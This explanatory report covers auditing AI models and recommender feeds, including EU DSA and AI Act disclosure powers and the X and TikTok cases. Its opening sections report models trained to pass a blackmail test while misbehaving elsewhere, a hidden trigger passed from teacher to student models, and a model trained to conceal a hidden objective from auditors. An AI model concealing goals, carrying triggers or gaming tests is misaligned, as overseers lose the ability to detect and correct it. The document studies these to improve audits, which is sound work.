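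Every response in the original training set showed the assistant refusing to misbehave, so an auditor could have read all 10,000 without finding a fault. A good score on the test would then have seemed to confirm that the training had worked, even though the training had in effect prepared the model for that test. Kutasov and colleagues warn that this kind of training makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

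Results from Anthropic's released models support the same conclusion. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic did train on such dilemmas, almost never used blackmail on the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in very different situations. Anthropic had also changed other parts of the training between the two models, so the dilemmas may explain only part of the difference.

The evidence that training on reasons generalises better is good but not conclusive. The advice data contained more reasoning than the original examples but also put the assistant in a different role, and either change could explain the broader improvement. One comparison does support the emphasis on reasons. Misbehaviour on the test rose from about 1% to 19% when the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote its advice to better fit the company's principles. Both sets of advice were meant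 to follow those principles, and a reader checking only for harmful suggestions might have approved both.

### Whether a specification tells testers where to look

Supporters of process audits can reply that a specification can help testers decide what to try even if it doesn't reveal what a model learned. CoinRun is the best example. A tester who knew that the coin earned the reward and always lay at the end of the level would move the coin and see the agent run past it. Similarly, she would shuffle the options in the maths questions. In both cases she needs the training data as well as the reward.

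A tester who sees from the records that Claude's training included dilemmas like those in the test will discount a good score and try other situations. The records don't show which ones she should try, and Kutasov and colleagues accept that their own evaluations may have missed some.

The reply is weakest for subliminal learning. The student's task is to continue lists of numbers, which gives a tester no reason to ask about owls or chess, but a record of the teacher's training can provide one. Dubiński and colleagues trained one teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name, then trained students on its number lists and probabilities. The students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with those names and never on prompts with male names or no names. A tester who knew how the researchers had trained the teacher would try names immediately. A tester who didn't know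 might still notice the French, but could easily miss a model that gave women slightly different medical advice.

Training history can also help predict behaviour. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 100 agents to find objects of a particular shape and colour in mazes, most of them in two stages with different objects. Preferences from the first stage often survived the second, so a record of the latest stage alone would have been misleading. With the whole history, a fairly simple model could predict much of what the agents would choose in new mazes. A chatbot's training history is far more complicated, so there is no reason yet to expect the same accuracy.

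Anthropic researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and to conceal it when asked, then had four teams investigate, as reported in VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*. The three teams with the model's weights and samples of its training data found the objective, and the team that could only send queries did not. This favours giving auditors more than query access, but only one team was limited to queries, so chance or differences in skill may partly explain the result. The successful teams had both the weights and the data, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would have done with the training records alone.

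## What European law lets auditors demand

The teams that searched for a hidden objective at Anthropic had only the access the company chose to give them. In the European Union, two laws can force a company to open its records. Both impose duties on companies even when nobody has accused them of wrongdoing, unlike the lawsuit that exposed Google's records. The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers online platforms and search engines, and is strictest for "very large" ones, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The AI Act covers AI systems, including the general-purpose models behind chatbots. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises the very large services and the developers of general-purpose models.

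### Who sees what on a large platform

Under the DSA, different people can see different parts of a recommender system, the software that chooses what each user sees.

| Who | What they can see | Article |
|---|---|---|
| Users | The system's main parameters, in the terms and conditions | 27 |
| The public | Risk and audit reports, without the confidential parts | 42 |
| The yearly auditor | All relevant data and premises, and answers to questions | 37 |
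| Approved researchers | Data for studying risks to society | 40 |
| The Commission and the national regulator | Data for checking compliance, and explanations of how algorithms work and how the company tested them | 40 |
| The Commission | Records and staff during inspections, and databases and algorithms | 69, 72 |

Users are entitled to the least information. Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces Article 27, which requires platforms to explain in plain language why they suggest certain information, including the most significant criteria and the relative importance of the parameters. The law firm Freshfields notes that platforms don't have to list every parameter and that the article doesn't apply to search engines. If the rule had existed in 2018, Facebook would probably have had to tell users that comments counted for more than likes, but it could probably have left out the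 point values, which were 30 for a significant comment and 1 for a like.

Very large services must also assess the risks they create for society, at least once a year and before they launch any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The adopted text of the DSA, published by the Council of the European Union, includes risks to public health and elections. Companies must consider how the design of their recommender systems affects these risks, and they must keep the supporting documents for at least three years. That period is rather short. Under the same rule, documents supporting an assessment of Facebook's point system from January 2018 could have been deleted before Haugen's leak in 2021.

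Researchers apply for internal data through a national regulator, the Digital Services Coordinator. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding. A researcher could ask X for the results of past experiments with the weight its ranking algorithm gives to replies, if the results would help explain a risk to society. But Article 40 gives access to data, so it probably doesn't let her order a new experiment.

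The Commission has the strongest powers. During an inspection, its officials and the experts it appoints can require explanations of a company's algorithms and question key staff, according to the copy of Article 69 in Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)*. Under Article 72 it can order a company to provide access to databases and algorithms and to keep documents.

These rules will soon apply to ChatGPT, which the European Commission designated a very large search engine on August 31, 2026, according to its list of supervised services. The extra duties start four months after the Commission notifies OpenAI, so around the end of the year. An auditor could then ask OpenAI for the rating guides used in Project Lily, if they are relevant to a duty she is checking. The Commission hasn't yet published its decision, which should clarify how much of ChatGPT counts as a search engine.

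### What the yearly audit can establish

The company pays for its own audit, as companies do for audits of their accounts. The DSA has rules meant to limit the conflict of interest this creates. An audit firm can't have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, can't audit the same company for more than ten consecutive years, and can't accept a fee that depends on the result. The firm still has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with a client that might hire it for several more years.

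The auditor gives one of three opinions: positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless the opinion is positive, she must recommend specific measures, and the company has a month to adopt a report that sets out how it will carry them out or justifies doing something else. If she couldn't audit part of the system, she must explain why. These explanations are the first thing to look for in a published audit, because a positive opinion on the other parts doesn't cover the part she couldn't audit.

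One way to audit the terms and conditions under Article 27 is to switch off one signal at a time and count how many posts in the top ten change. This is harder than checking the terms against an internal document, but it is a better test because the document could be out of date, or could list the signals accurately without showing which ones matter. Suppose the terms name likes as the main criterion, but switching off likes changes one of the ten posts and switching off viewing time changes four. The terms would be misleading even if the system does use likes as described. The Commission's rules for these audits explicitly allow measurements and experiments on algorithms, so an auditor could ask to run this test.

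The audit checks whether a company has met its legal duties, and optimising for engagement isn't in itself a breach. A platform could truthfully tell users that it ranks posts by predicted replies and still get a positive opinion on Article 27. The auditor has more scope to object under Article 35, which requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks a company has identified. If internal experiments showed that the weight on replies was helping false medical claims spread and the company didn't change it, the auditor would have good grounds for a negative opinion.

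What auditors can demand depends on the company having identified the risk. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, reports that none of X's three yearly risk reports assessed Grok, the AI chatbot built into the platform. The omission is understandable in the first report, because X began deploying Grok widely only in 2024, but not in the later ones. Between late 2025 and early 2026, users had Grok produce at least 23,000 sexualised images of children. One of the reports had classified the spread of such material as a "low risk item".

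The DSA requires companies to assess their service and its "related systems". Vergnolle argues that Grok is at least a related system, and that platforms shouldn't choose which parts of their service to report on. The argument is persuasive, though the Commission has not yet ruled on it. If a platform leaves a system out of its report, an auditor could find every statement in the report accurate and still miss the omission. She should therefore start with her own list of the systems that users encounter.

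### The Commission's case on X's feed

On December 18, 2023 the Commission opened formal proceedings against X that cover, among other things, how the company manages the risks of its recommender system. In January 2025 it took three further steps, which EU Reporter's *Commission addresses additional investigatory measures to X in the ongoing proceedings* describes:

- It requested internal documents on the recommender system and any recent changes to it, by February 15.
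- It ordered X to keep internal documents about future changes to its recommendation algorithms, from January 17 to the end of 2025.
- It requested access to some of X's commercial APIs, technical interfaces to its content, to examine content moderation and how accounts go viral.

So the Commission was asking for evidence about both process and outputs. If a document showed that the weight on replies had changed, officials could check whether argumentative posts then spread further. Outsiders at the time had only the code from 2023.

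X then announced it was replacing the system. On January 26, 2026, the Commission extended the proceedings to cover the switch to a recommender based on Grok, as reported in EUbusiness' *Brussels orders probe into X over Grok sexual images* (2026). The documents X had to hand over in February 2025 therefore described a system it was about to retire. They can still help show whether X broke the law at the time, but they reveal little about the new feed.

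On the same day, the Commission opened a separate investigation into the Grok chatbot. One question is whether X produced a risk assessment before it deployed Grok's features, according to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). Earlier that month, the Commission had extended the order to keep documents to cover everything about Grok until the end of 2026, according to GDN Online's *EU Commission has ordered X to retain all Grok documents*. The order will expire in a few weeks unless the Commission extends it again.

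The Commission's case on X's recommender system is still open after almost three years, and the Commission's list, updated on November 6, 2026, shows no preliminary findings on it. X has since published its weights voluntarily. The Commission has the power to check whether X's servers use those weights, but it has published nothing that shows whether it has done so.

The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 over its blue checkmark, its database of advertisements and its failure to give researchers access to public data, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. None of these grounds concerns how X ranks posts, although better access to public data would help outsiders study the results of that ranking.

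The European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that X then promised eligible researchers free access to public data and agreed to stop using its terms to forbid them from collecting it automatically. An external auditor will check the changes. The Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, considered the whole plan insufficient because the audit measures were insufficient. The Commission still accepted the plan in July 2026, after clarifying several points that X must take into account. X has six months to carry it out.

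DSA cases are often slow. inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*, a German news report, counts 20 preliminary findings of a breach but only three companies fined. Critics call the Commission hesitant. It replies that its decisions have to survive in court and that it wants improvements more than fines. Both reasons are fair, but a feed can change many times before a case ends. An annual auditor is more likely to catch a bad ranking weight while it is still in use.

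### TikTok and the weight of viewing time

On November 6, 2026, the European Commission reached the preliminary view that TikTok's "For You" feed draws people into "rabbit holes" of similar videos about subjects such as sadness or body image, according to its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*. The Commission also considers that the ranking algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to users' express choices, such as pressing the "not interested" button, as summarised in the Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny*. The Commission suggests that TikTok stop using viewing time as a signal and test the algorithm regularly.

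An outsider could test part of this by opening a new account, watching sad videos to the end, pressing the button and counting how many more appear. If sad videos kept appearing, she would know that the button didn't work well, but not whether viewing time was the cause.

Even with a table of TikTok's weights, an auditor might not be able to tell which signal has more influence. As with X's weights, the auditor would also need the system's predictions.

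TikTok rejected the findings, saying that the Commission's statements are inaccurate and "distort our platform's architecture", according to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*. The public can't tell who is right without the evidence. Virkkunen (2025), the Commission's vice-president responsible for technology, wrote in *Parliamentary question* that the findings of ongoing investigations are confidential. In another case, the Commission refused a request for the documents TikTok had supplied about the 2024 presidential election in Romania, and the applicant complained to the EU's ombudsman, according to the European Ombudsman's *The European Commission's refusal to give public access to documents*. So even when a regulator can compel disclosure, the public may learn less than it did from the Facebook leak.

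### What AI developers must write down

Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation on each model. Annex XI of the AI Act lists the minimum contents, which include "what the model is designed to optimise for". Developers must also describe their training methods, the reasons for their main design choices, the sources of their training data, and how they filtered it. For the most powerful models, they must add details of their evaluations and, where applicable, of adversarial testing and fine-tuning.

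The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, and national authorities can request this documentation. Companies that build products on a model get a shorter version, which need not include what the model is designed to optimise for. The public gets a summary of the training data. Developers of free, open-source models do not have to produce the technical documentation unless their models pose a "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models.

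These models have no equivalent of the DSA's yearly audit. An independent auditor has no right to the documentation under Annex XI, though the Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. The Commission can also request access to the model, including its source code, if the documentation isn't enough to determine whether the developer has complied.

As adopted in 2024, the Act applied the documentation duty to new models from August 2, 2025 and let the Commission enforce it from August 2, 2026. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

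How useful the documentation is depends on how much detail the Commission requires. A developer could list every reward signal and its weight, or it could write only that its model is designed to give helpful, accurate and safe answers, which is true of almost every chatbot and wouldn't help an auditor. Annex XI also requires the "relevance of the different parameters, as applicable", but doesn't specify whether "parameters" means the numbers inside the model, the settings of the training run or the weights in the reward. The reward weights would be the most useful for a process audit.

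If the duty had applied to OpenAI's flattering update of April 2025, a detailed file would have listed the new signal based on users' ratings, and a regulator could have asked how OpenAI had tested it. A file could not have revealed the goblin problem, because OpenAI itself didn't know at first that the Nerdy reward favoured mentions of goblins. Nor would a file reveal why student models picked up a preference for owls, unless its description of where the data came from also named the teacher model and its instructions.

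### Checking that the records are true

Auditors of company accounts have long had to rely on records written by the people they audit. ISAE 3000, their international standard for other subjects, defines two levels of confidence. For limited assurance, the auditor reports only that she found nothing to suggest a serious error. For reasonable assurance, which the DSA audits require, she has to test enough to state her own conclusion.

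A common formula shows how much testing that takes:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Audit risk is the chance that a serious error exists and the auditor misses it. Inherent risk is the chance that such an error arises, control risk is the chance that the company's own checks miss it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests also miss it. If inherent risk is 40%, control risk is 50% and the auditor wants an audit risk of 2%, she can accept a detection risk of 10% (40% × 50% × 10% = 2%). If the company's checks turn out to catch nothing, control risk rises to 100% and detection risk has to fall to 5%. For an error that affects 1% of records, the auditor then needs a random sample of 299 records instead of 230.

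The percentages for the first two risks are largely guesses for a reward model or a feed, because nobody has the decades of experience with such errors that accountants have with errors in invoices. The formula is still useful because it shows that an auditor who finds a weak control should test more wherever that control mattered.

To check whether a settings file is true, an auditor can work backwards from the scores. Suppose a feed's log shows these predictions and totals, and only likes and replies count:

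| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 10% | 1% | 0.10 |
| Post B | 20% | 1% | 0.15 |

The posts differ only in the chance of a like, so 0.10 × (weight of a like) = 0.05, and the weight is 0.5. Likes account for 0.05 of post A's score, which leaves 0.05 for a 1% chance of a reply, so a reply has a weight of 5. If the company's file gives a reply a weight of 1, the file is wrong or something else is affecting the score. With more types of action, she needs at least one post for each unknown weight, and she has to know about any later adjustments.

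The company could also have altered the log. She could check for this by opening some accounts of her own, recording what the feed shows them, and then asking for their log entries. To avoid being caught, the company would have to falsify the log consistently without knowing which accounts were hers.

Missing records are harder to find because sampling the company's archive can't reveal them. An auditor has to start with outside evidence of work that should have been recorded there. For rater guidelines, this could be the payments to contractors. She could pick 59 batches of paid work at random and ask for the version of the guide that raters followed for each. If 5% of all batches used a version the company hasn't disclosed, the chance that her sample includes at least one of them is 95%. For training runs, she could compare the computing bills with the documented runs and ask about any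 large difference.

Records also need protection from later editing. A company could give a regulator a digital fingerprint of each settings file on the day the file takes effect. Any later change to the file would produce a different fingerprint, but this check would not detect a file that was false from the start.

None of this rules out a determined fraud. Brundage and colleagues propose a level of assurance meant to do so, but it is not yet feasible. "Reasonable assurance" under the DSA is a more modest standard, so a positive audit opinion doesn't prove that nobody lied.

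The threat of a fine does not always give a company a financial reason to tell the truth. A breach of the DSA can cost up to 6% of a company's yearly worldwide turnover, as the European Commission (2024) noted when it sent X its first preliminary findings. The maximum for giving the Commission false or incomplete information is 1%. Suppose a company's true records would prove a breach and lead to the full 6% fine. If it lies, it pays both fines, 7% in total, if the Commission catches it, and nothing otherwise. If the probability of being caught is c, the expected fine is 7c% of turnover, so lying lowers the company's expected fine unless c is greater than about 86%.

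This counts only fines and assumes the Commission would impose the maximum, but the Commission often settles for much less. For example, it has accepted commitments from TikTok and closed a case against Meta after concessions. If honesty costs a company the equivalent of 1% of turnover, lying is cheaper only when the chance of being caught is below about 14%. Lenient settlements can therefore make records more truthful, as long as companies that hide evidence don't get them.

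### Trade secrets, privacy and gaming

Companies object that their ranking systems and training methods are trade secrets. That is a good reason not to publish everything, but it doesn't justify much secrecy towards an auditor bound by confidentiality. The DSA makes a similar distinction. A platform can ask the national regulator to amend a researcher's request if the data would expose trade secrets or weaken the platform's security. Confidentiality must not hinder the yearly audit, but the platform can remove confidential information from the published audit report.

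Keeping the weights secret may matter less than companies suggest. X published its weights and remains in business, though it withheld the trained model and user data, which would be most useful to a competitor. A developer's exact mix of rewards may be more sensitive, because a rival could try it on its own model without the developer's data.

Privacy is a more serious objection when the records are about users, as in Project Lily, because removing names does not always hide who wrote a conversation. An auditor can avoid the problem in some tests by scoring invented answers with a reward model or examining a feed through her own accounts. For other tests, she could run her analysis on the company's computers and take away only totals for large groups. But to learn whether raters misunderstood what users were asking, someone has to read what the users wrote.

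The last objection is that people will exploit any criterion they know about. Suppose a spammer can buy 1,000 fake likes for $10 or 1,000 fake comments for $50. If the spammer doesn't know the weights, likes look like the better deal. Under Facebook's old system, ignoring the multipliers for how close people are, the likes would earn 100 points per dollar and the comments 600, so a spammer who had seen a published table of the weights would know to buy comments.

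A 2019 EU regulation requires search engines to describe their main ranking parameters but lets them withhold information that would, with reasonable certainty, allow people to harm or deceive consumers by manipulating the results.

Secrecy offers limited protection, however. Political parties in Poland and Spain adapted to Facebook's ranking without seeing its weights, because they could see which posts did well. Spammers can run the same kind of experiment more easily and on a larger scale. Honest publishers are less likely to do so, so hiding the criteria can put them at a disadvantage.

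The damage from publishing a criterion also depends on what it rewards. If a search company announces that it rewards correct doses on medical pages, the easiest way for publishers to exploit this is to publish correct doses, but if it rewards long pages, they will simply write longer ones. A company that fears publication would ruin its criteria may be relying on a poor proxy, and an auditor should ask why it has that fear. Spam filters are an exception, because even a good filter stops working once spammers know its exact threshold. A platform could reasonably publish what it is trying to increase and roughly how much each signal counts, and show the thresholds only to auditors and regulators.
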